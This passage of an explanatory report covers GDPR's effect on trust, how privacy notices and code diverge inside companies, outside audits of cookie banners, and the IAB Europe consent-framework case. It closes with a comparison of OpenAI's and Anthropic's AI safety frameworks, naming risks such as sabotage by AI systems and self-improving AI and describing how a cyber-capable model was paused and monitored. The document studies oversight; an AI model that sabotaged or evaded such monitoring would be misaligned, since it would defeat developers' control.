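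The original team found no effect on trust. Farrell used a slightly different method that adjusted for each person's earlier answer, and estimated that the GDPR text raised trust in Google by 0.08 points and in Facebook by 0.07. Only the Google result was statistically significant, and only weakly. Among people who hadn't read the text, average trust was about 3.7 for Google and 2.6 for Facebook, so gains of this size would hardly matter. The margins of error make a gain of more than about 0.2 points unlikely for either company.

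The experiment may have missed part of the effect. As Farrell points out, people who answer the same question twice in one survey may repeat their first answer to avoid seeming indecisive. Many Germans also had firm views of Google and Facebook by late 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. People might respond differently to a company they don't know.

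The text may even have made some people more wary. Those who read it were about 7.6% less comfortable with Facebook sharing their data for commercial purposes. This was the only clear effect among six combinations of organisation and purpose, so it could be a chance finding. But explaining people's rights could plausibly also remind them why they might need those rights.

British survey results also show little sign of a general rise in trust. In a 2021 survey by the UK regulator, which Buckley and colleagues cite, 9% of people said their trust in how organisations store and use personal information had increased over the past year, 68% said it had stayed the same, and 23% said it had fallen. The question covered only one year, so it could have missed a rise soon after GDPR took effect. About 79% of the 102 workers in the 2024 paper agreed that GDPR had improved privacy, but people can believe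 this and still distrust the companies that have to follow the law.

Website use didn't increase either. Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, studied 6,286 websites and estimated that GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. This is weak evidence about trust, because consent pop-ups could put people off a site they trust, and limits on marketing could mean fewer people hear about it. But any gain in trust was too small to outweigh these effects.

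None of these studies tests whether a company can win trust by advertising its own compliance. Participants in the German experiment learned about the law, but not about anything Google or Facebook had done to follow it. A company will also struggle to advertise its compliance through its privacy notice, since only 13% of people in a 2019 EU survey cited by Buckley and colleagues said they read privacy statements in full.

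## How privacy promises and software come apart inside companies

Lawyers usually write a company's privacy notice and developers write its software, so the two stay in agreement only if someone keeps comparing them.

Suppose an online shop promises in its privacy notice to share customers' data only with the payment and delivery companies listed there. A lawyer writes the promise, a product owner (who decides what the software should do) turns it into tasks, and developers build a checkout that keeps it. A year later, the marketing team wants to know how visitors move around the site, so a developer spends an afternoon adding a tracking tool. The tool sends data to a company that isn't on the list, which makes the notice wrong even though it was written in good faith.

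In *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 developers about how this happens. Seven were in Germany, five in the UK and one each in Italy, Poland and Portugal. Eleven came through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and four through the researchers' professional contacts. All wrote code and had to know at least that their software needed a privacy policy (another name for the notice). Eight worked for companies with 250 or more employees.

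The interviews averaged 55 minutes and used mostly open questions, such as how the developer kept the policy up to date as the software changed. The researchers labelled each relevant passage in the transcripts, grouped similar labels into themes, and sorted the themes into three categories. For example, they put one developer's remark that he had told his team what customer data he was storing into a theme about informing colleagues of changes. They stopped recruiting when new interviews added nothing relevant.

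This method can show how things go wrong, but not how often. The paper attributes views to "several" developers without giving numbers, and the researchers did not inspect anyone's code or policy. The developers recruited through Prolific knew the study's subject before they volunteered, so they may have been more interested in privacy than most of their colleagues.

### From legal text to code

A policy can be wrong from its first draft. Some developers said that lawyers wrote policies without asking them how the software worked, and that legal teams had nobody with the technical knowledge to find out. In their view, the lawyers mainly wanted to remove legal risk and often kept the wording broad on purpose. Broad wording is less likely to become false. If the shop's notice had promised only that it "may share data with partners", it would have stayed true despite the new tracking tool, but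 would have told customers much less.

One healthcare developer dealt with the language problem by writing a glossary with the compliance staff. It explained where the company stored data, what could go wrong, and terms such as encryption. He said this kind of cooperation takes a lot of time.

Next, someone has to turn the legal text into tasks. An architect of human resources software described working for a client who demanded that certain data no longer identify people. He had to trace the data through the reports, the databases and every small service in the system, because each might hold a copy. A one-sentence promise in a policy can require changes in many parts of the software, and missing any of them breaks the promise.

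In some companies, product owners or managers handled all contact with the lawyers, and developers received finished instructions. This saves developers time, but the lawyers learn about the software second-hand. A developer at an e-commerce company said the product owner had to understand what data went to outside firms in order to tell the lawyers. If the product owner misunderstands, the lawyers may approve something the software doesn't do.

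Developers can also make mistakes when they build software. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which most professional developers produced solutions that broke GDPR, even though the researchers gave them a privacy-sensitive task. They also cite a Polish case in which a technical error during a move to a new platform exposed students' personal data online.

Testing can catch some of these errors. The human resources architect tested his changes and had to prove to the client that they worked before the software went live. That client was a business that could demand proof, whereas someone reading the shop's privacy notice has to trust it without proof.

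### When the software changes

When a policy and the software don't match, developers can change either one. Saha and colleagues found seven kinds of activity that mainly affected the policy and five that mainly affected the software.

A developer at a large property company said that when his team wanted to add an outside tool, it recorded the details in a spreadsheet and asked the lawyers to assess the tool and write a new passage for the privacy policy. Sometimes the lawyers strongly advised against a tool because its supplier reserved the right to pass data on, and the team looked for an alternative. At another organisation, developers who stopped using a tool deleted the relevant passage themselves and then told the lawyers. "I don't think we even wait for approval," one of them said.

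Customers are better off if the shop removes the tool, which keeps its original promise, than if it adds the tracking company to its list, which makes the notice accurate but leaves them with less privacy than they were promised. An outsider who later finds that the notice matches the software can't tell which the shop did. GDPR limits the option of changing the notice, because a new notice alone doesn't make it lawful to use old data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose it was collected for.

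Either way, someone first has to notice that the policy and the software don't match. Saha and colleagues conclude that companies had no structured way to keep a policy accurate after it was written. Companies did not routinely update the policy when the software changed, unless a developer took the initiative or an audit took place. Even developers who suspected a mismatch lacked the time, resources or authority to act on it.

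This conclusion seems a little stronger than the interviews support. One developer had to get legal approval before collecting more data about his audience. The healthcare developer considered software unfinished until its documentation was up to date, and his company trained staff to recognise when to consult the compliance team. These routines are real, but they mostly depend on someone recognising that a particular change affects personal data. A developer who adds an outside component to make a page load faster may not think of it as a privacy matter.

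Teams also rely on other companies' notices. The property company's developers sometimes asked ChatGPT to summarise a supplier's privacy policy and point out GDPR problems. This might reveal a worrying clause, but it can't reveal that the policy is out of date. The shop could then publish an inaccurate notice because it relied on its supplier's inaccurate one.

Small changes may be the easiest to miss. One developer said privacy got more attention when a team first built a product than when it made later changes. The healthcare developer's team had agreed with compliance staff to relax some of the documentation and stop testing the whole app before every minor fix. That seems sensible when a security hole needs closing quickly, but a series of minor fixes could leave the documentation well out of date.

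### Why mismatches last

The developers gave three kinds of reasons why their companies did not do more. Saha and colleagues group these reasons as sources of symbolic compliance.

Most generally, developers said that business interests came before privacy. A software architect at a large media company thought the lawyers and privacy team mainly wanted to protect the company: "It's all about making sure the business can't get criticized." The human resources architect said his clients resisted privacy requirements that removed features, because they saw that compliance might save them from a lawsuit but didn't bring in money. Developers also said their companies took privacy more seriously when their reputation was at stake. That gives a company a reason to make its privacy policy look flawless whether or not it is accurate.

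Developers also mentioned tight deadlines, too little money for security tools and a lack of expertise. A developer at a start-up said that if the company ever hired a privacy specialist, the specialist might well tell the team it had done everything wrong. He suspected many start-ups were in the same position.

Finally, some working practices discouraged people from raising problems. At the property company, managers passed requests for new features to the developers without first asking the lawyers whether they were allowed, so the developer had to take the question back up himself. He worried that if he missed something, the company could receive a €10,000 legal warning and he would probably get the blame. Another developer complained that any question about data meant consulting a "huge chain" of people. This gives developers a reason to stay silent, since asking takes time straight away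 and a mistake harms them only if someone later finds it.

The researchers call all this "symbolic compliance", but the term fits some of the reasons better than others. It clearly fits a legal team that wants an impressive policy and shows no interest in the software. It fits less well for a start-up that has no privacy specialist and may be unable to afford one. The start-up's policy could be just as wrong, but more money or free advice might fix it, while a company content with appearances would need a stronger reason to change.

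### Impact assessments as paperwork

Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy professionals about how impact assessments and other internal checks work in practice. He also attended industry conferences, surveyed people at technology companies and their suppliers, and read trade journals.

A former Google employee described the company's privacy review as "compliance-style" and recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Another interviewee, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, said that nobody wanted to stop creativity. Both interviews took place in 2016, two years before GDPR applied. They show that box-ticking was already familiar in at least one large company with a privacy team, but not how companies responded to the law.

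Waldman's later fieldwork, reported in *Industry Unbound* (2021), covered the GDPR period. He spent nearly four years interviewing people, observing design work and reviewing internal procedures. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, put the number of interviews at 125.

Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *Ari Waldman Interview*, that he had seen the impact assessment reduced to a small chart on engineers' desks at two companies. One of these companies told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box, indicating that their work posed no privacy risk. An engineer who follows that instruction produces a complete record of assessments without assessing anything. The staff who had written the form said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

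Waldman spent more than a week with a medium-sized company's privacy team, which produced many reports, policies and assessments. The team called its review of the company's products "comprehensive", but it had looked only at their privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie choices. A team could find a confusing notice this way, but it would not find the shop's tracking tool unless the notice already mentioned it.

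Waldman also noticed a change in what people meant by risk. GDPR asks companies to assess risks to the people whose data they use. The professionals he interviewed for the 2020 article knew this, but a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen focused on fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Secretly using the data of a million people who will never find out could do a lot of harm while posing little risk to the company, so an assessment that measures only the company's risk would rate that plan as safe.

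Waldman accepts that talking about the company's risk has advantages. The threat of a large fine gets executives' attention and gives privacy staff more influence, as the earlier interviews with executives also suggested. But he objects that staff then try to reduce the company's exposure. They might do this by collecting less data, which helps customers, or by writing a better defence of collecting it.

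### The case that internal checks work

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer then at Stanford, rejected Waldman's conclusion in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019). He said that internal processes "work really well" because when they fail, people can lose their jobs or go to jail, and companies can face prosecution. He also argued that large companies have no practical alternative. Google, which he represented in a 2011 FTC investigation, has dozens of products, and he thought nobody could formally audit them all regularly.

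Unlike most critics, Gidari had seen how a large company handles privacy under pressure from a regulator. If outside auditors can't cover every product, as he argues, companies need internal assessments, but those assessments may still find little. He argues that they work because failure has serious consequences. Yet he also told Axios that penalties should be much higher, and pointed out that Facebook's share price rose after the FTC fined it $5 billion. If the penalties are too weak to worry a company, there is less reason to believe his explanation of why the assessments work.

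Google's settlement with the FTC required regular assessments by an independent assessor. Waldman read a redacted version of the first report and found that it supported its conclusions mainly by citing Google's answers to the assessor's questions. The assessor may have seen more than the public version reveals, but readers of that version can't tell whether Google had the adequate privacy programme it described.

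Solove agrees that privacy law and compliance have significant shortcomings, but thinks that many legal provisions and company privacy programmes are good on the whole. He also sells privacy training, so he has some interest in companies keeping these programmes. Earlier research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan was also more favourable. They interviewed chief privacy officers, several of whom saw the law as a minimum and talked about being responsible to consumers. However, they chose people whom the profession regarded as leaders, while Waldman also interviewed engineers lower down.

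Both accounts could be right about different companies. In the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, Waldman himself said that the "biggest difference" between companies was how strongly they backed their privacy procedures. Employees could discuss a form seriously at one company and just tick the boxes on the same form at another.

Waldman remains critical of assessments as a form of regulation. In *Testimony of Ari Ezra Waldman* (2026), he told California legislators in March that a regulator should do more than require companies to write assessments and keep them on file. He wants continuing outside monitoring and limits on what products can collect.

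### What privacy professionals expect inspectors to find

Interviews with a few dozen people, or even 125, can't show how common these problems are. The largest direct survey of insiders on this question came from noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that campaigns for stricter enforcement of privacy law. In 2023 it questioned 1,048 data protection officers and other privacy professionals for its *DPO survey*, and 74.4% thought that an authority inspecting an average company that handles user data would find "relevant violations".

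In the same survey, 56% said it was hard to convince sales and marketing departments to comply. This matches the shop example, where marketing asked for a tracking tool. The survey respondents are people whose job is to resist such requests.

Fines were the strongest influence on companies. Decision Marketing's *Revealed* reports that about 67% of respondents said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 62% said even a fine against another organisation would have some effect. According to the same article, just 1.3% of GDPR investigations end in a fine. Many investigations may find no serious violation, so the rate may be higher among companies that seriously broke the rules. Still, the figure suggests that authorities rarely use the measure professionals consider most effective.

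The noyb percentages warrant caution because the group has filed around 800 enforcement cases, according to PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*, and it recruited respondents through its own channels. People who follow a campaign for stricter enforcement probably think violations are more common than other professionals do.

The question was also about an average company, which most respondents had never inspected, and people may judge other companies more harshly than their own. In the Irish survey described earlier, 73% of compliance staff called their own organisations fully or materially compliant. The two results are compatible, since a materially compliant company can still have a violation that an inspector would consider relevant.

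In a survey by the profession's own association, the IAPP, just 9% of respondents claimed full compliance (*Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR*, published after the law's first anniversary). The IAPP sells training and certification, but it doesn't campaign for enforcement as noyb does. Its figure can't confirm the 74.4%, because full compliance is a much higher standard than having no relevant violations. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that the impression of widespread non-compliance arose only because noyb asked its supporters.

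A second survey supports Waldman's account of impact assessments. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 510 professionals. Among those working at controllers, 82% thought current risk assessments led to a predefined outcome. Respondents also said impact assessments took considerable work and offered people limited protection.

noyb recruited these respondents through its social media accounts and newsletter, and most worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. Their estimates of time spent on GDPR tasks added up to far more than a realistic working week. noyb therefore used the answers only to compare tasks with each other. People who misjudge their own hours that badly may also misjudge how many assessments have a fixed outcome, though a figure of 82% leaves a lot of room for error.

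The respondents rated the duty to tell people how a company uses their data as very useful, perhaps because a company has to find out what it does with the data before it can tell anyone. They were much more sceptical about contracts with outside firms that process data for a company. About 80% called these contracts hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance", and 85% said the suppliers usually dictated the terms. A company may therefore promise customers that its cloud provider will handle their data in a certain way, even though it has little power to make the provider do so.

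### Who is in a position to know

The people in these studies had different jobs, and each job shows a different part of the process.

| Group | What they can describe at first hand | What they may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Budgets, priorities and how the company responds to the threat of fines | What the code collects |
| Data protection officers and other privacy professionals | Policies, assessments and resistance from other departments | Changes that developers don't report |
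| Developers | What their part of the software does and whether anyone asked them about it | Legal advice and other teams' code |

An executive can truthfully say that the company takes privacy seriously and spends heavily on it, without knowing about the tracking tool. The data protection officer may not know about it either, because GDPR protects the officer's independence but doesn't require developers to mention every new component. The developer knows about the tool but may not know whether the policy covers it or whether the law allows it. At the property company, the lawyers sometimes urgently asked the developer to remove everything about a project from the website. He suspected that a legal warning had prompted these requests, but didn't know whether the lawyers would tell him.

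Each group also tends to blame another. Developers said lawyers cared too much about protecting the business, the privacy staff in Waldman's account said engineers didn't understand privacy, and noyb's respondents had trouble with sales and marketing. These complaints may be accurate, but they also protect the people making them from blame.

Admissions that make the speaker look bad deserve more weight. The start-up developer who thought a specialist might condemn his team's work had nothing to gain by saying so, and neither did the healthcare developer who described relaxing the documentation rules. The complaints are also more credible where they support each other. Developers said that lawyers rarely asked them for technical details, and Waldman found a privacy team that reviewed products by looking at their policies and consent buttons, so in both accounts nobody was checking the privacy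 notice against the code.

Even a completely honest developer can usually report on only one or two products. To estimate how many privacy notices are wrong, researchers have to compare them with the data that websites and apps collect and send.

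## What outside checks found behind GDPR compliance claims

Most website tracking passes through the visitor's browser, so anyone can record it without the company's help. Much of it relies on cookies, small pieces of text that a website or an outside firm stores in the browser and reads later. An advertising firm with cookies on thousands of sites can recognise the same person on all of them. Under GDPR and an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, a site needs the visitor's consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary, and ignoring the cookie banner doesn't count as consent. A "reject" button implies that the site will respect a refusal, and an outsider can test this by clicking the button and recording which cookies the browser still receives.

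### One test, step by step

Suppose the online shop from the previous section puts up a banner with a "reject" button, but nobody connects the new tracking tool to the button. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, described a program that could catch this. On the shop's site, it would:

1. Open the site from an internet address in Germany and check that the page is in one of eleven languages it can handle.
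2. Look for a banner, meaning an element that mentions cookies and either sits on top of the page or matches a list used by ad blockers.
3. Click through the banner's buttons and settings, work out which button means "reject", and read what the banner says the cookies are for.
4. Click "reject", check that the banner disappears, visit several other pages on the site, scroll to the bottom of each, and record every cookie.
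5. Sort the cookies by features such as their name and expiry date. If at least two look like advertising or analytics cookies, count the site as having ignored the refusal.

On separate visits, the program accepts cookies, closes the banner, saves the default settings or does nothing. Its two-cookie rule misses some violations to reduce false positives, so the shop would pass if its tool set only one cookie. An ordinary desktop computer can test about 300 sites an hour this way, or nearly 100,000 in two weeks.

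### What happened after a refusal

Bouhoula and colleagues started with 97,090 websites popular in the EU and UK and successfully tested 85,443. They found at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the sites they tested.

| Potential violation | Sites it could apply to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No banner, despite advertising or analytics cookies | 64,828 | 32.0% |
| An "accept" button but no "reject" button | 33,431 | 56.7% |
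| Advertising or analytics cookies before any choice | 48,843 | 73.4% |
| Advertising or analytics cookies after "reject" | 16,231 | 65.4% |

The researchers checked 500 sites by hand to see how often the program was wrong. It had correctly flagged 49 sites that ignored a refusal, missed 29 and wrongly flagged 5. If the same proportion of flags was wrong in the full sample, the 65.4% would fall to about 59%, before adding any sites the program missed.

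Not every cookie set after a refusal is a proven breach. About 16% of the sites that set such cookies claimed a "legitimate interest", a legal ground other than consent. A taskforce of European regulators has said this can't replace the consent the ePrivacy Directive requires. But a regulator would still have to confirm each case by hand before imposing a fine. Bouhoula and colleagues blame a mixture of ignorance and malice, which fits what developers said about how mismatches arise.

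The most popular sites were more likely to show a required cookie banner, but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among sites in the top 1,000 in their country, 24.4% lacked a banner they needed, compared with 55.8% in the least popular group. But when the popular sites had a "reject" button, 70.1% of them set advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal, compared with 57.2% in the least popular group. Bouhoula and colleagues call this a "façade of compliance". Popular sites may fail more often simply because they work with more advertising firms. Either way, a visitor who trusted a site because of its careful banner would have been misled, much as people were misled by TRUSTe's seal years earlier.

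Earlier studies reported different rates, partly because they counted different things. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 UK sites that used ready-made banners from one of five suppliers. According to Bouhoula and colleagues, only 11.8% of the sites complied with the law, and 32.5% treated people as having consented before they made a choice. When Bouhoula's team repeated the second measurement on 12,300 sites with banners from the same suppliers, it got 72.2%. Bouhoula's team also recorded the cookies, whereas the earlier study had looked only at the banners.

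Clicking "reject all" instead of "accept all" doesn't always make much difference to how many outside companies run code on a site. *User Tracking in the Post-cookie Era* (2021) found that the median site had 16 when the visitor made no choice, 17 after "reject all" and 19 after "accept all".

Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, tested 1,793 popular sites and found at least one consent violation on 96% of them when visited from the EU. Their test was stricter than the one behind Bouhoula's lower figure. A site failed if a single cookie was missing from the banner's list, even if it respected every other choice.

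*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted requests to tracking companies instead of counting cookies. Sites with a banner made an average of 43.4 requests before any choice and 218.5 after the visitor accepted, so the banners seem to have held back a lot of tracking until then. But on 62% of the 602 sites where the researchers managed to refuse, tracking still rose above its starting level afterward. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that it is technically feasible for sites to wait for the visitor's choice before tracking.

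### Evidence that companies changed

Cookie banners have become more likely to offer a "reject" option since 2018, and some of that change followed pressure from regulators. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The archives miss many banners, so these figures are probably too low, but the trend is clear.

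In France, the largest increase in sites offering a way to refuse cookies began after the data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over the missing "reject" button. The fines became public around the turn of 2022, and by March about 16% more French sites in the sample offered this option. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works for the French authority, saw no similar increase after it published its recommendations on cookies or when the grace period for following them ended.

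Across 23 countries, however, published guidance had a stronger correlation with compliance (0.62) than the number of enforcement cases did (0.42). A country with an active regulator may also have companies and customers who care more about privacy, so neither figure shows what caused the improvement. Complaints may also have improved compliance. In May 2021, the campaign group noyb filed complaints against 500 sites that used OneTrust's banners, and 42% of the sites had fixed the problems by August.

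The study measured whether a "reject" option was present, not whether it worked. The button became more common after regulators punished companies for leaving it out. Bouhoula's team found that about two-thirds of such buttons failed to stop the cookies, so part of this improvement may be symbolic.

Other studies measured tracking itself. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found that outside companies' cookies on UK websites fell by an average of 10% after GDPR took effect. Before-and-after comparisons like this can't rule out other causes. Tang and colleagues avoided that problem by visiting the same sites from different places, and found almost 12 more cookies per site in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, than in Ireland. The companies evidently could limit their tracking, and limited it more where GDPR applied.

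The strongest evidence of change comes from firms' data storage and processing, which customers never see. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and processed between 2015 and 2021. They compared EU firms with similar US firms in the same industry, before and after GDPR, to remove trends that affected both groups, such as the general growth of cloud computing. Two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing about 26% less data and processing about 15% less than they would have if they had kept pace with the US firms.

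EU firms could have fallen 26% behind US firms in data storage without deleting any data. If both had started at 100 units and US firms had doubled to 200, for example, EU firms would still have grown to 148. The gap opened gradually, according to a summary in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements*, as one would expect if companies were changing their habits and systems over time.

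Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they left out firms with several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which rarely have much other storage. This suggests the drop didn't come from EU firms moving their data to another provider or to their own computers. The results also held without firms that used web services, so the drop wasn't just a side effect of cookie banners.

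The study's records show how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what the data was, so some of the missing data may have had nothing to do with people. The study also left out multinationals, so we can learn little from it about the companies whose tracking worries people most.

### How both findings can be true

A company can handle data better than it used to and still break the law. If the online shop removed five of its eight trackers in 2018 but kept the other three running after visitors refused consent, a study of tracking over time would show a large improvement, while Bouhoula's program would probably detect a violation. The high violation rates are the share of sites with any failure of a certain kind, while the economic studies measure average amounts.

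Companies probably cut back most on the data that was worth least to them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that GDPR raised the cost of storing data by about 22%, through duties such as keeping records, securing the data and answering deletion requests. This gives a company a reason to delete old files it has little use for, even if no customer ever finds out. But advertising cookies bring in money, and a site that really honours refusals loses some of it.

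*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews research up to March 2022 and similarly argues that the law's effectiveness has several dimensions. The shop's customers would be right to think that GDPR had reduced the data companies hold about them, but they couldn't rely on the shop's "reject" button to work.

### Certification under GDPR

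Articles 42 and 43 of GDPR let a company ask an accredited certification body or a data protection authority to check and certify its compliance. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the company remains fully responsible for obeying the law. Unlike TRUSTe, which wrote its own rules, these certifiers must use criteria that a regulator has approved after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

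A certificate under Article 42 covers particular uses of data and cannot cover a whole company, according to Europrivacy, a certification scheme valid across the EU. An online shop could certify how it handles data for deliveries without anyone examining its marketing, so a customer who sees a seal needs to check what it covers. Europrivacy's assessors review documents, take samples, run technical tests, inspect premises and interview staff, which is far more than a visitor with a browser can do.

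Some schemes are narrower still. Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA excludes services aimed specifically at children under 16, data that two organisations control jointly, and any organisation that hasn't officially appointed a data protection officer, according to the EDPB's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*. The register has 17 entries, but several are versions of the same scheme and at least two are rules for accrediting certifiers, which leaves about ten distinct schemes. It doesn't list the companies that hold certificates, so readers can't tell from it how common certificates are.

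Certification could be a good signal in Spence's terms, because a careless company should find it harder to pass. But few schemes are on offer, which suggests that most companies still rely on their own claims. An uncertified company could be careless or could have decided the certificate wasn't worth the trouble.

### The advertising industry's consent framework

Many websites instead rely on the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a shared scheme run by IAB Europe, a digital advertising trade association. The TCF is meant to help websites and advertising companies collect consent in line with GDPR. According to SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025), a banner that uses the TCF records the visitor's choices in a string of letters and numbers and shares that string with advertising companies. Those companies check the string to see what the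 visitor agreed to before they take part in the automated auctions that decide which advert appears.

Data can still leave the browser after a visitor refuses tracking. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes a basic flaw in this kind of opt-out system, in which sites still contact advertising companies, tell them the visitor has opted out, and trust them to discard the data. Outsiders can see that the data was sent but not whether the companies discarded it.

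Matte and colleagues (2020) checked whether TCF sites recorded people's choices correctly and found that only 5% stored consent after a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues examined 2,548 TCF sites with a "reject" button and found that 81.9% set advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. The studies used different sites in different years, but the gap is so large that many sites must have recorded the refusal correctly and set the cookies anyway. TCF sites did worse than average, though the TCF itself may not be to blame. Bouhoula and colleagues suggest that the more cautious banner suppliers had already left the scheme because of its legal troubles.

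On 2 February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority found that IAB Europe, which thousands of companies relied on to help them comply with GDPR, had broken the regulation itself. The authority fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan to fix the problems. IAB Europe had no legal basis for handling the TC strings that record people's choices, and it had given the public too little information. Harbottle & Lewis' *Joint Controllers, TC Strings, and OpenRTB* also lists weak protection against tampering with the strings and a failure to take basic steps such as carrying out an impact assessment and appointing a data protection officer.

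IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only offered the industry a standard and didn't control anyone's data. A Belgian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 that the strings can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for them. But Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that this responsibility did not automatically extend to what advertisers did with people's data afterwards.

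The Belgian court gave its final ruling on the fine on 14 May 2025, and both sides welcomed it. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural reasons but agreed with its reasoning and confirmed the fine. IAB Europe (2025) emphasised the annulment and its own limited role. *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, by the complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, denies that the court annulled the decision and quotes passages that set aside only three points. Whether or not the ruling counts as an annulment, the court upheld the fine and the violations in running the TCF, but rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions.

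The plan for fixing the TCF took even longer. The authority approved it in January 2023 and then agreed to suspend it during a further appeal. In January 2026 the court annulled the approval, because the plan rested partly on the broader view of IAB Europe's responsibility and the authority hadn't heard IAB Europe's side first. IAB Europe (2026) called the ruling an opportunity for "a reset". The authority had to decide again, nearly four years after its original decision.

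IAB Europe had voluntarily made some changes in the meantime, according to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*. Advertising companies in the TCF can no longer claim a legitimate interest in personalising adverts and must ask for consent. This tightens the rules, but it doesn't help visitors when a site ignores their refusal.

### What made these checks possible

Researchers could test websites without permission because the behaviour was visible from outside, so companies couldn't prepare or choose which pages to show. Bouhoula and colleagues also kept their detection models private until publication so that sites couldn't adapt to them, though a site could now try. Outside observation also mattered in the Belgian case. When IAB Europe argued that the TCF was only a standard, the court pointed to records by bailiffs and notaries who had watched it process people's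 data.

Researchers can use a browser to see what data leaves it, but not to find out whether a company deletes old records or reuses them for another purpose. Demirer and colleagues could see more of what companies did internally only because a cloud provider had its own records of what its customers stored, and even then they couldn't tell whether the data was personal.

The companies didn't write the standard, so a site can't pass by promising less. Many banners, for example, say only that the site uses cookies "to improve user experience". If a site with such a banner also set advertising cookies, Bouhoula's program counted the vague wording as a violation. Regulators disagree about some details of the standard, though, such as whether "reject" has to be as prominent as "accept".

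## What AI developers' safety frameworks promise

Researchers could test cookie banners against a legal standard that the websites' operators hadn't written, but anyone checking an AI developer has to start from the developer's own safety framework. Some sentences in that framework are much more binding than others.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have six parts. The developer names a risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, adds safeguards if it has, gives someone the power to decide what happens next, and publishes a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, define these parts differently.

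| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | Two for weapons, one for each other risk |
| Evaluation | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then deeper expert tests if needed | Whatever evidence Anthropic judges relevant, set out in a risk report |
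| Safeguards | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Anthropic's own plans, kept separate from what it recommends to the industry |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Published report | Test results and reasoning for major releases | A risk report every three to six months |

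Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

OpenAI treats cyberattack as one of three main dangers, while Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic could still discuss cyberattacks in a risk report, because the threats listed in its policy are only the minimum it must cover.

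OpenAI also counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or gravely injured, or $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a severe one under OpenAI's framework.

Neither company relies on test scores alone. If a model exceeds one of OpenAI's warning scores, the internal advisory group looks at all the evidence before deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often. These are good reasons, but without a fixed test, outsiders can't point to a result that would clearly oblige Anthropic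 to act.

### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's release of a model called Astra in September 2026 shows how the parts of its framework fit together. Under the framework, a model's cyber ability is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. It is Critical if the model can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
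- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

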